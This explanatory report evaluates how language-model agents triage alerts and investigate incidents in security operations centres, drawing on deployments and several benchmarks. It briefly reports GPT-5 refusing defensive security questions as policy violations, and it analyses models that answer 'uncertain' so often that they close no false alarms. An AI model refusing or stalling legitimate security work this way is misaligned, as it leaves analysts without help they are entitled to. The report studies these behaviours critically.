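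A conventional anomaly detector called an Isolation Forest scores each sample of telemetry in microseconds, and only unusual samples go on to the agents, so most events never reach a language model. Berroubache writes in InfoQ that the team at first sent too many events to the agents and noticed the cost and delay only under production load.

The system has five agents:

- The triage agent classifies unusual events and decides whether a pattern is new.
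- The context agent looks up information about the equipment involved and its recent history.
- The detection engineering agent writes a rule for a new pattern, along with test data.
- The response agent proposes a way to contain the threat.
- The reviewer agent approves or rejects proposals, or passes them to a person.

Suppose the triage agent detects an unfamiliar pattern on a component that carries customer traffic. It queries the context agent about the component, then sends tasks to the detection engineering and response agents at the same time. These messages use A2A, an open protocol for communication between agents. Each message includes the task, a deadline, any constraints and links to background data, which the agents fetch through MCP, an open protocol that connects models to tools. Every message about a case carries the same tracking number, so people can reconstruct how the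 system reached a decision.

The sample message in InfoQ is a request for a Sigma rule with a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. If one item in 10,000 were an attack, a rule at that limit could still produce about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

The reviewer's safety limits are written in ordinary code rather than in a prompt. In the sample code, the system deploys a new rule automatically if the rule could affect no more than 0.5% of customer traffic and the agent's confidence is at least 0.7. For containment, such as isolating equipment, the action can affect no more than 0.2% of traffic and confidence must be at least 0.9. The system refers an action to a person if confidence is too low, the action is hard to reverse, or it involves especially sensitive equipment. Analysts receive these cases in a chat application, with the agents' reasoning attached, and can approve, dismiss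 or investigate them. According to the article's text, the reviewer also asks a person about actions that could affect too much traffic, but the sample code rejects them outright.

So people write the safety policy and check some of the rules after deployment, instead of approving every rule before it goes live as they would with Sigma-Hunter. One weakness is that the agent proposing an action also estimates its own confidence and how much traffic the action could affect. The code applies the limits reliably, but a bad rule might still get through if the agent is overconfident.

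### What the operator measured

Berroubache reports in InfoQ that the average times to detect and respond to incidents each fell by about 40%. The agents also wrote more than 80 rules, and the human work needed for a new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes.

The claim of 12 times less human work comes from that last figure and covers only rule writing. At 15 minutes each, 80 rules would take people about 20 hours instead of 240. But Berroubache says nobody would otherwise have written these rules, so the benefit is mostly wider coverage rather than time saved.

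The 40% figure comes from an internal evaluation that compared the system with the operator's previous one on the same types of incident. The new system also added an anomaly detector, easier access to equipment data and automatic responses, each of which could have saved time without a language model. The team spent a year improving the system and may have tuned it to these types of incident. A fairer test of the language models would compare the new system with and without them.

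Berroubache does not report how many incidents the evaluation included, how many attacks the system missed or how many false alarms the new rules raised. It is also unclear how much of the evaluation took place in live operation. In June, he told CNCF readers that the system was "currently in active development with a rollout underway". The results are encouraging, but they come from the system's builder and are little evidence of how much the language models contributed.

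### A university team's results

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report evidence from another working SOC, at a large university. They have no apparent connection to the telecom operator, but they built the tool they evaluated. The tool investigates alerts and drafts reports rather than writing rules, and it cannot change systems. It mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model, on the university's own hardware.

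Between April and July 2026, six analysts used the tool on 108 alerts. They kept at least part of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The tool labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious but that students at the university often set up.

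The three heaviest users closed alerts in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the tool saved them 30–50% of their time. Their estimate relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand, and one analyst estimated just 8 minutes for a routine alert. The analysts also chose which alerts to use the tool on, so they may have picked ones that suited it. The estimate is close to the telecom operator's 40%, but it measures the time analysts spend on each alert, not how quickly the team detects or stops an attack.

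## Sorting true alerts from false ones: a study of constrained tools

The work a triage system saves depends heavily on how often it answers "uncertain", which the university's tool often did. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) gave four models a fixed procedure, a short list of permitted searches and the option of answering "uncertain". The models were GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, all small or cheap and well behind those on sale in December 2026.

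The test used two 30-minute stretches of logs from the same web server, one with no malicious activity and one in which an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to get in. For each, the researchers made up an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour", as a basic anomaly detector might produce. Each model investigated each alert 100 times.

### The workflow step by step

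1. A program summarises the logs of Suricata, a network intrusion detector. The overview gives the number of events and alerts, the most frequent kinds of alert and the busiest network addresses.
2. The model plans the investigation. It picks up to four predefined queries, such as which addresses caused the most alerts or which web pages the alerts involved. It may also write one database query of its own, and it must choose keywords for a text search of the system and login logs.
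3. A program checks the plan and runs it. The database queries can only read data from the 30-minute window, and each returns at most five rows.
4. In a separate call, the same model summarises the results and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt tells it never to invent evidence.
5. In a final call, the model sees only this summary and gives a verdict. It may answer "malicious" or "benign" only if its confidence is high. If more evidence might settle the matter, it can send the case back to step 2 once. If the evidence is still inconclusive after that, it must answer "uncertain".

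With these limits, the investigation takes few resources and the model cannot change anything. The model may also miss evidence, because it cannot look back far enough to see the start of an attack that began an hour before the alert.

### One alert through both versions

Eilertsen and colleagues also ran a baseline that went straight from the overview to the verdict. For the alert raised during the attack, the overview contained network activity but no login records, and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs.

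In the full workflow, the model can search the login records for words such as "failure". The sample outputs show 286 failed logins for a user called "daryl", all from one address, and repeated requests for a login page. The final verdict is "malicious", with a confidence of 0.9 and advice to reset daryl's password immediately. GPT-5-mini answered "malicious" in all 100 runs of the full workflow.

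No model ever answered "malicious" in the baseline. With the workflow, the four models recognised the attack in about 93% of runs on average:

| Model | Attack: malicious / uncertain / benign | No attack: malicious / uncertain / benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% / 2% / 3% | 1% / 14% / 85% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% / 6% / 0% | 1% / 10% / 89% |
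| Gemma 3 27B | 81% / 15% / 4% | 0% / 48% / 52% |

The workflow changed both the procedure and the evidence, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model, saying both versions had the same data. But the baseline never included the failed logins, which were probably the best evidence of the attack.

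The baseline also misclassified the attack as benign less often than the paper's text suggests. Eilertsen and colleagues write that every model made this mistake, but their counts show it only for Gemma. Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 99% of runs and Qwen3 in 65%.

The 100 runs all repeat the same incident. They show that GPT-5-mini recognises this attack consistently, but give very little evidence of how many other attacks it would recognise.

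### What "uncertain" does to the queue

GPT-5-mini never called the harmless alert benign. In 98 of 100 runs it requested a second round of evidence, and it still answered "uncertain" every time. This answer is understandable, because a few short searches that find nothing don't prove that nothing happened. But if a person has to review every uncertain alert, the model closes no false alarms.

Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and an analyst needs 13 minutes to triage each one. Thirteen minutes is about the average for manual triage in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou), from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference. Suppose also that each model treats all alerts as it treated the two in the experiment, and that analysts read every alert the model doesn't call benign.

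| Model | Alerts to read per day | Analyst hours | Real alerts closed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 4.3 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini could still help analysts decide which alerts to read first. It answered "malicious" in every run with the attack and "uncertain" in every run without it, so analysts could start with the 10 malicious alerts. Their total workload would stay the same unless the model's summaries made each alert quicker to review.

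### Is missing an attack worse?

Eilertsen and colleagues defend this caution, arguing that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than avoiding uncertain ones because calling an attack benign is worse than giving an analyst extra work. In the example above, Qwen3 saves 16.6 hours a day but wrongly closes a real alert about every three days, or one for every 55 hours saved. Organisations might accept that if the alert were for a routine scan, but few would if it were the only sign of a serious break-in.

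But a triage system must do more than avoid missing attacks to be useful. A program that always answered "uncertain" would never dismiss an attack either, and GPT-5-mini gave only that answer in the baseline. The researchers' argument also depends on the model handling some of the alerts itself, which GPT-5-mini did only for the attack. Claude 3 Haiku closed 89% of the harmless runs and never dismissed the attack, so GPT-5-mini's extra caution had no benefit on these two alerts.

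*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides much better evidence for caution. It simulates a large company with 26 types of attack. When Gemini 4 was allowed to close any alert, false positives fell from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected were left with no alert. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 17 were. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect record on one attack is therefore little reason to let it close alerts freely.

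Canale also tested a compromise in which fixed rules limit what the model may close. Rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident that they are benign. In three simulated runs, the outcome for 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 25. In three new runs, it lost 4 of 23 such attacks. This version also combined related signals better before the model saw them, so the results are not due to the rules alone.

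Sending everything to people also brings back alert fatigue. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts, notes that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%. An analyst who has just closed 90 harmless "uncertain" alerts may well close a real one too. The researchers' defence is therefore most convincing when "uncertain" alerts are rare enough for people to investigate properly.

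### Classifying alerts without tools

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. They collected 178 alerts in a small lab network, 104 from simulated attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Each model received one alert at a time with a short prompt, and had to label it a true or false positive and give it a priority of low, medium, high or critical. The models had no tools and could not answer "uncertain".

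| Classifier | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 | Correct priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 96.2% | 90.5% | 0.74 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.2% | 73.0% | 0.77 | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 70.3% | 0.77 | 30.3% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 93.3% | 33.8% | 0.86 | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.3% | 54.1% | 0.80 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.7% | 55.4% | 0.74 | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 29.7% | 0.73 | 49.4% |
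| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 10.8% | 0.68 | 50.0% |
| Linear SVM | 89.4% | 13.5% | 0.90 | not tested |

When the models could not answer "uncertain", their different levels of caution led to different kinds of error. Olmo 3 labeled almost every alert an attack, which would leave an analyst with nearly as much work as GPT-5-mini's constant "uncertain" answers. DeepSeek-R1 removed most of the false alarms but missed 46 of the 104 real alerts.

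The best classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple statistical method that is far cheaper to run than a language model. It had the advantage of training on labelled alerts from the same lab, while the language models saw no examples. Most of the attacks came from a standard testing toolkit, so the SVM may have partly learned to recognise that toolkit. Still, a SOC with plenty of labelled alerts should probably try a similar classifier first.

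The models' priority ratings were scored against the severity levels of the detection rules that raised the alerts, rather than an analyst's judgement. Every model did worse than a program that labelled all alerts "low", which would have been right 76.4% of the time. The dataset has 136 low-priority alerts but only 74 false alarms, so at least 62 of the real attack alerts count as low priority. A model that rated one of these urgent was marked wrong, even though an analyst might agree with it. The scores therefore mainly show that the models do not reproduce the tools' severity ratings, and are much weaker evidence about whether they can tell what is urgent.

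### Gathering context for analysts

In the workshop paper, Banstola and colleagues give the model the more modest job of collecting evidence and drafting a report for an analyst to check. Their agent uses gpt-oss, running on a university's own machines. For one alert, it found the suspicious connection in the network logs, checked the destination's reputation, traced the connection to a particular laptop and looked up the owner. An analyst would otherwise have had to use several separate tools to do this.

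Two of the researchers processed eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with the agent. The average time per ticket fell from 13.1 to 8.5 minutes. At that speed, the 100 alerts in the earlier example would take about 14 hours instead of 22, even if the model closed none of them.

The order of the attempts made a big difference, though. The agent took 56% less time than manual work when the researchers worked by hand first, but only 4% less when they used the agent first. First attempts took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, but on different tickets. The study used eight tickets and the analysts were the tool's own developers, so this is weak evidence for any particular time saving.

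The agent corrected one of its mistakes only after an analyst told it which evidence to examine. The alert was for a possible SQL injection using a function called REVERSE. The agent relied on the alert's wording and the sender's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to look at the actual request, which was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

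### How much depends on the model and how much on the procedure

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this question. It compares six procedures for GPT-4.1, each using the same search tools and the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack.

Five of the procedures were common ways of organising a model's work, such as searching repeatedly or having the model review its own answer. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.371 to 0.744. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Self-review did harm. In one version, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The models also tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. With one procedure, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found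 nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something.

The sixth procedure, AIDA, is meant to avoid these problems. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation. AIDA scored 0.958, missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Attacks accounted for 18.0% of all alerts, so this caution added very little to the analysts' queue.

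The size of this gain may not carry over to other data. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have scored about 0.99, beating AIDA without a language model, although nobody could have known this in advance. The researchers also refined AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same attack scenario. On another scenario from the same family of datasets, AIDA scored 0.927.

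They then kept AIDA fixed and changed the model, using 300 of the alerts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098, while Qwen3.5 9B, which is almost the same size, scored 0.952 and matched GPT-4.1. Three larger models scored between 0.656 and 0.777. Models also differed widely in other tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96% of 100 alerts correctly and GPT-4o mini 75%.

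Performance depends on the combination of model and procedure, so neither contributes a fixed share. Changing the procedure shifted GPT-4.1's score by almost 0.6, and changing the model shifted AIDA's by more than 0.8. A good procedure can make a small model as useful as a much larger one, but only if the model follows it. A SOC that replaces the model in a working triage system should therefore retest the whole system, including how often it answers "uncertain".

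## Answering an analyst's questions about an incident: SIABENCH

After triage confirms that an alert is real, an analyst needs to find out how the attacker got in, what they did and what they took. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, built SIABENCH, a benchmark that tests how well language models answer these questions. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, published in March 2026, they tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents. They also had four of the models triage 135 alerts. The two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and most of the others date from 2024.

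The incidents come from three websites that train junior analysts. The evidence includes recordings of network traffic, copies of a computer's working memory, malicious files, phishing emails and server logs. The agent works in a virtual machine with standard forensic tools. It can run any command and install more tools, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues limited their models to a few permitted searches.

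### How the agent investigates a port scan

In a port scan, an attacker tries to connect to many of a computer's ports, the numbered channels that its services listen on, to find out which are open. One of the paper's examples asks who carried out a scan:

1. The agent receives a description of the incident, the names of the evidence files, some suggested tools and one question.
2. The model reasons about what it needs and chooses an action. Here it opens a command line and uses tshark, a traffic analysis tool, to list the connections in the recording.
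3. A program runs the command. The output shows the address 172.20.10.4 repeatedly trying to connect to 172.20.10.5 on different ports.
4. The output is long, so a program splits it into five parts. The same model summarises the first part and updates its summary after reading each of the others.
5. The model uses the summary to choose another command, give an answer or give up. The agent then moves on to the next question about the incident.

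A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the answers with the known solutions.

### Removing clues from the questions

The training websites' questions often gave away part of the answer. One asked, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?", which reveals that a scan took place. SIABENCH instead asks whether there was any evidence of port scanning and, if so, which address was responsible. It also removes clues from other questions, such as the type of a malicious file or the number of addresses the attacker used. The incident descriptions are reworded and the files renamed so that models are less likely to recall published solutions.

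Rewriting a question could make it easier or harder. GPT-4o mini answered the original port-scan question by looking at which addresses exchanged the most traffic, and wrongly named the victim. After the question was rewritten, it counted connections to each port and correctly named the attacker. But when another question no longer mentioned that the attacker had visited a PHP page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for other file types and gave up. The SIABENCH paper gives only these two examples and does not measure the overall effect.

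The new questions still contain hints. A question about port scanning directs the agent to look for a scan, even if it doesn't reveal whether one took place. Jajodia and colleagues accept this because they want to test the skills of a junior analyst, who often works on specific questions from a senior colleague.

### Most questions answered, few incidents solved

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and fully solved five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four, GPT-4o solved three, and no other model solved more than one.

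This table gives the average share of questions answered correctly, with the number of fully solved incidents in brackets.

| Evidence | Difficulty | Incidents | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Easy | 4 | 29 | 86.7% (2) | 86.0% (2) |
| Memory | Medium | 2 | 16 | 85.0% (1) | 81.7% (0) |
| Memory | Hard | 1 | 15 | 33.3% (0) | 26.7% (0) |
| Malware | Easy | 2 | 11 | 81.7% (0) | 91.7% (1) |
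| Malware | Medium | 3 | 23 | 80.5% (1) | 76.4% (0) |
| Malware | Hard | 1 | 12 | 41.7% (0) | 41.7% (0) |
| Network traffic | Easy | 3 | 25 | 87.7% (0) | 92.5% (1) |
| Network traffic | Medium | 4 | 52 | 86.1% (1) | 84.9% (0) |
| Network traffic | Hard | 1 | 10 | 100% (1) | 90.0% (0) |
| Emails, logs and other | Easy | 3 | 25 | 94.4% (2) | 86.1% (1) |
| Emails, logs and other | Medium | 1 | 11 | 54.5% (0) | 63.6% (0) |

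Both models did best on network traffic, averaging about 88%, and worst on malware, averaging about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's memory forensics score fell from 86.7% on easy incidents to 33.3% on hard ones, but the hard score comes from a single incident, in which it answered 5 of 15 questions correctly. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8 of the 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every question right in the only hard network incident, so these results are weak evidence about hard incidents in general.

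### How errors add up over an incident

Solving a whole incident is much harder than answering a typical question because one mistake is enough to fail. The incidents have an average of 229 / 25 ≈ 9.2 questions each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 18.3% of all questions. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, its chance of solving an average incident would be

0.817^9.2 ≈ 16%,

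or about 4 incidents out of 25. It actually solved 8, mainly because its errors were concentrated in the harder incidents. Doing the same calculation separately for each row of the table gives about 7.6.

Under the simpler assumption, a model would need to answer about 93% of questions correctly to solve half the incidents, and about 99% to solve nine in ten.

Eight correct answers out of nine can help an analyst, especially if the agent shows its evidence, but planning containment around incomplete findings is riskier. If the attacker in the invented incident had also created a second account and the agent missed it, resetting the employee's password would not keep the attacker out.

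### Why the models failed

Models failed by giving a wrong answer, giving up or running out of turns. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 62.9% of questions, often because it kept repeating the same command. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8%, usually after four or five failed attempts.

The newest models rarely gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11.5% of questions wrongly, ran out of turns on 5.2% and gave up on 1.6%. GPT-5 answered 14.9% wrongly. Wrong answers are the worst of the three failures for an analyst because they don't show that the agent needs help.

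For both models, the main cause of failure was that later questions depended on earlier ones. If the agent cannot extract a malicious PDF from a traffic recording, for example, it cannot answer any of the questions about what the PDF does. The second cause was incorrect commands, such as commands with the wrong syntax for a tool.

With some models, a longer investigation may indicate a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 4.5 steps on average to reach a correct answer and about 7 to reach a wrong one. GPT-5 showed no such consistent pattern.

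GPT-5 also flagged the researchers' defensive questions as policy violations, so a safety refusal obstructed legitimate security work.

### Repeated runs and newer incidents

SIABENCH ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task to test consistency, using settings meant to make the output repeatable. Scores varied fairly little, though GPT-4o's varied more on medium and hard incidents. Both models sometimes used different commands for similar questions, and one bad command could change the final answer. SIABENCH did not repeat the runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, so the difference between eight solved incidents and five could be partly luck.

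Models may also have seen solutions to these incidents in training, since people have published them online. To check, the researchers tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven incidents published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions (60%), compared with 69% on the main benchmark. GPT-4o answered 25 (37%), compared with 55%.

Jajodia and colleagues conclude that memorised solutions had little influence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still clearly ahead and both models still struggled to solve whole incidents. But both models scored lower on the new incidents, even though the researchers had not reworded the questions. The new incidents may simply have been harder, or memorisation may have raised the original scores. On four other recent incidents, most of them easy, GPT-4o answered 15 of 20 questions and GPT-5 answered 17. The researchers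 left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its training data was too recent, so the benchmark's best result has not been checked in this way.

### Which parts of the agent help

The researchers removed parts of the agent one at a time and tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Asking one question at a time helped all three models. When GPT-5 received all of an incident's questions at once, its scores fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of evidence.

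The summaries mattered most for models with small context windows. Without them, GPT-4o exceeded its limit in 11 of the 25 incidents and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. GPT-5, with a window of 400,000 tokens, never exceeded its limit. Summaries still raised its memory forensics score from 64.9% to 76.3%, perhaps by removing irrelevant output, but slightly lowered its malware score.

Older models did much better when told to reason before each action. Without this instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's malware score fell from 68.9% to 35.3%. GPT-5 did about as well without it, probably because it already reasons before it acts.

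SIABENCH scores may understate what weak models know about security, because the models also have to operate the tools. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 17.5% of the questions about easy network incidents. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) gave models retrieved evidence, and a Llama model had a recall of 81% across 17 network incidents, while most GPT models had 64–69%. The two studies used different incidents and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

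### Triage with the evidence supplied

In the triage tasks, the agent received an alert from a network intrusion detector and a recording of about 10,000 packets of traffic, and had to decide whether the alert was a true or false positive. SIABENCH tested four models on alerts from two public datasets. This table combines the results.

| Model | Real attacks recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
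|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 34 |

GPT-5's results are impressive, though a model that misjudged 2% of harmless alerts would have about a 20% chance of getting all 80 right. The task is also easier than triage in a working SOC. Tsegai and colleagues point out that SIABENCH gives the agent the relevant recording, while their own test makes it search for evidence through a SIEM. And 100 of the 135 alerts come from a dataset that keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so the agent probably had little unrelated traffic to sort through.

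### Multiple-choice questions: CyberSOCEval

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested interpretation without an agent. Each model received the evidence and a multiple-choice question that could have several correct options. It got credit only if it selected every correct option and no others.

In the malware test, models read a report of what a malicious program did in a sandbox and answered 609 questions with up to ten options each. They got between 23% and 34% right, compared with 0.63% for random guessing. In the other test, they answered 588 questions about 45 threat intelligence reports and got between 43% and 53% right when they read the reports as images. Giving the models extracted text raised these scores by 5 to 10 percentage points.

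The strict scoring may understate the models' ability. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get only about 35% of such questions right (0.9^10). The tested models also predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. Deason and colleagues say the scores can help compare models but do not predict accuracy in a particular organisation.

The SIABENCH paper describes it as surprising that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not do much better than other models, since they do in mathematics and programming. It suggests that models may need more training on security problems.

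### Finding the evidence: ExCyTIn-Bench

SIABENCH and CyberSOCEval give the agent the relevant files. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent find the evidence in a database of 57 log tables. The agent has to work out what each table contains, and it has up to 25 steps to query the database and answer a question. The researchers, many of them at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and recorded the telemetry. They first released the benchmark in July 2025 and have since added newer models.

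The researchers generated questions from a graph that links each alert to the users, machines, addresses and other items it mentions. A program picks two alerts, and a language model writes a question that describes the first and asks for an item linked to the second. In the invented incident, a question might describe the foreign login and ask which outside machine received the customer records. To answer, the agent could trace the employee's account to the file server, and then the file server to the outside machine. The researchers produced 7,542 questions this way and used 589 for testing.

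A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains findings from earlier steps on the path. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. A wrong answer that included findings from both steps would earn 0.56.

Microsoft (2025) reported in October that GPT-5 led with an average reward of 56.2%, and that lower reasoning settings reduced its performance by nearly 19%. In the 2026 version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with an average reward of 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 58.2%. Because the reward includes partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 60.6% of the questions correctly. Both models date from late 2025, so models on sale in December 2026 may well do better.

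Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.487, although it answered 81.7% of SIABENCH's questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 0.293, compared with 57.9% on SIABENCH. The lower scores are probably due in large part to the models having to search for the evidence, though the questions also differ. Across models, the share of database queries that worked was strongly correlated with the reward (0.86), but better models may simply be better at both querying and answering.

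GPT-4o's reward rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could try each question up to three times. However, the test used the known answers to decide when to retry and which attempt to keep, and an analyst investigating a real incident would not have those answers.

Wu and colleagues also removed the alerts from the database to simulate attacks that existing detectors had missed. GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alerts, the reward rose to 0.459, partly because the questions came from the alerts. Much of the agent's success therefore depended on other software having already detected the attack. The agent also had a specific question to answer, whereas *APTInvestBench* (2026), covered in the next section, supplies three unverified alerts and no questions.

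## Reconstructing a long intrusion with evidence: APTInvestBench

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled attacker, often backed by a government, who stays inside a network for a long time. To remove one, a SOC has to work out what the attacker did on each machine, usually from a few weak clues and a huge volume of logs. *APTInvestBench*, which researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory released in September 2026, tests whether agents can do this and support each finding with specific log records.

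APTInvestBench contains 56 attacks reconstructed from published reports and hidden among 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which come from the attacks. To limit costs, the main comparisons use only ten attacks, with 75 scored actions in total. They cover eleven models and four agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, is much closer to those on sale in December 2026 than most of the models in the earlier sections. The comparisons include no Claude or Gemini models.

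### From three leads to a report

The agent starts with three alerts, one from the attack and two from harmless activity, but it doesn't know which is which. It first runs a prepared search for each alert and then chooses its own searches, using a tool that can only read the logs. Finally, it writes a report that lists the attacker's actions and cites the records that support each one. Guesses go in a separate part of the report, where citations earn no credit.

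In one reconstructed attack by the group APT27, GPT-6 Astra started from an alert about a web request and found a later request for a page, error2.aspx. It found that the web server's own software had created that file, then traced several other programs, one of which had connected to an outside machine. After 22 searches and lookups, it had retrieved enough evidence to prove all 13 of the attacker's actions, but its report cited enough to prove only ten.

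### What counts as sufficient evidence

Proving even a simple action can take more than one record. The record of error2.aspx's creation identifies the program that created it only by an ID. A separate record, made when that program started, links the ID to the web server software. The report must therefore cite both records to prove which program created the file. A different combination of records that proves the same thing earns the same credit. With full logs, 70.1% of provable actions need at least two records, and 63.4% can be proved in more than one way.

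The researchers apply these rules at three points, which gives four counts:

- N is the number of actions the attacker took.
- R is the number of recoverable actions, those that the available logs can prove.
- O is the number of acquired actions, those that the records returned by the agent's searches can prove.
- K is the number of cited actions, those that the records cited in the report can prove.

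The share of all actions that the report proves is then

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O).

Suppose that an attacker takes 20 actions. The logs can prove 16 of them, the agent's searches return sufficient evidence for 8, and the report cites sufficient evidence for 6. Then

K/N = (16/20) × (8/16) × (6/8) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%.

In this example, four actions are lost to missing logs, eight to incomplete searching and two to incomplete reporting. Better searching would therefore help most. The benchmark's main score is K/R, here 6/16 = 37.5%, which doesn't penalise the agent for evidence that was never in the logs.

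A record counts as acquired once a search returns its ID, even if the agent sees only a shortened preview. O therefore doesn't measure whether the model read or understood the record.

### How much the available logs can prove

Organisations keep different logs, so the benchmark presents each attack under up to seven conditions, giving 370 cases in total. Endpoint logs come from the computers, and network logs from equipment that monitors traffic between them. The last column gives the share of the 75 actions that are recoverable under each condition.

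| Condition | Available records | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Endpoint logs | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Network logs | 37.3% |
| Tiered retention | 8 hours of endpoint logs, 4 to 6 hours of other logs | 65.3% |
| Group sampling | Endpoint logs and about half of the network activity | 94.7% |
| Targeted suppression | Everything except the proof of one chosen action | 85.3% |
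| Matched benign removal | Everything except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% |

An organisation with only network logs could prove at most 60% of these actions, however good its agent. Adding network logs to endpoint logs makes only nine more actions recoverable.

Six of the ten attacks last less than five hours, and the retention periods are artificially short to match. Short retention removes about a third of the actions. Real intrusions can last for months, so an organisation that keeps logs for a few weeks could lose the beginning of an attack in the same way.

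### Evidence acquired and evidence cited

Across all conditions, the eleven models found sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of recoverable actions and cited it in their reports for 25.0%. For the 43 cases with three or more recoverable actions, the last column of this table gives the share of reports that proved at least half of them.

| Model | Acquired (O/R) | Cited, of those acquired (K/O) | Cited (K/R) | Reports proving at least half |
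|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% | 37.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 64.6% | 30.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 55.8% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| Four older MiniMax models | 18.3–29.1% | 20.4–33.3% | 4.0–9.7% | 0–2.3% |

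The four older MiniMax models pull the averages down. Without them, the averages would be about 57% acquired and 36% cited.

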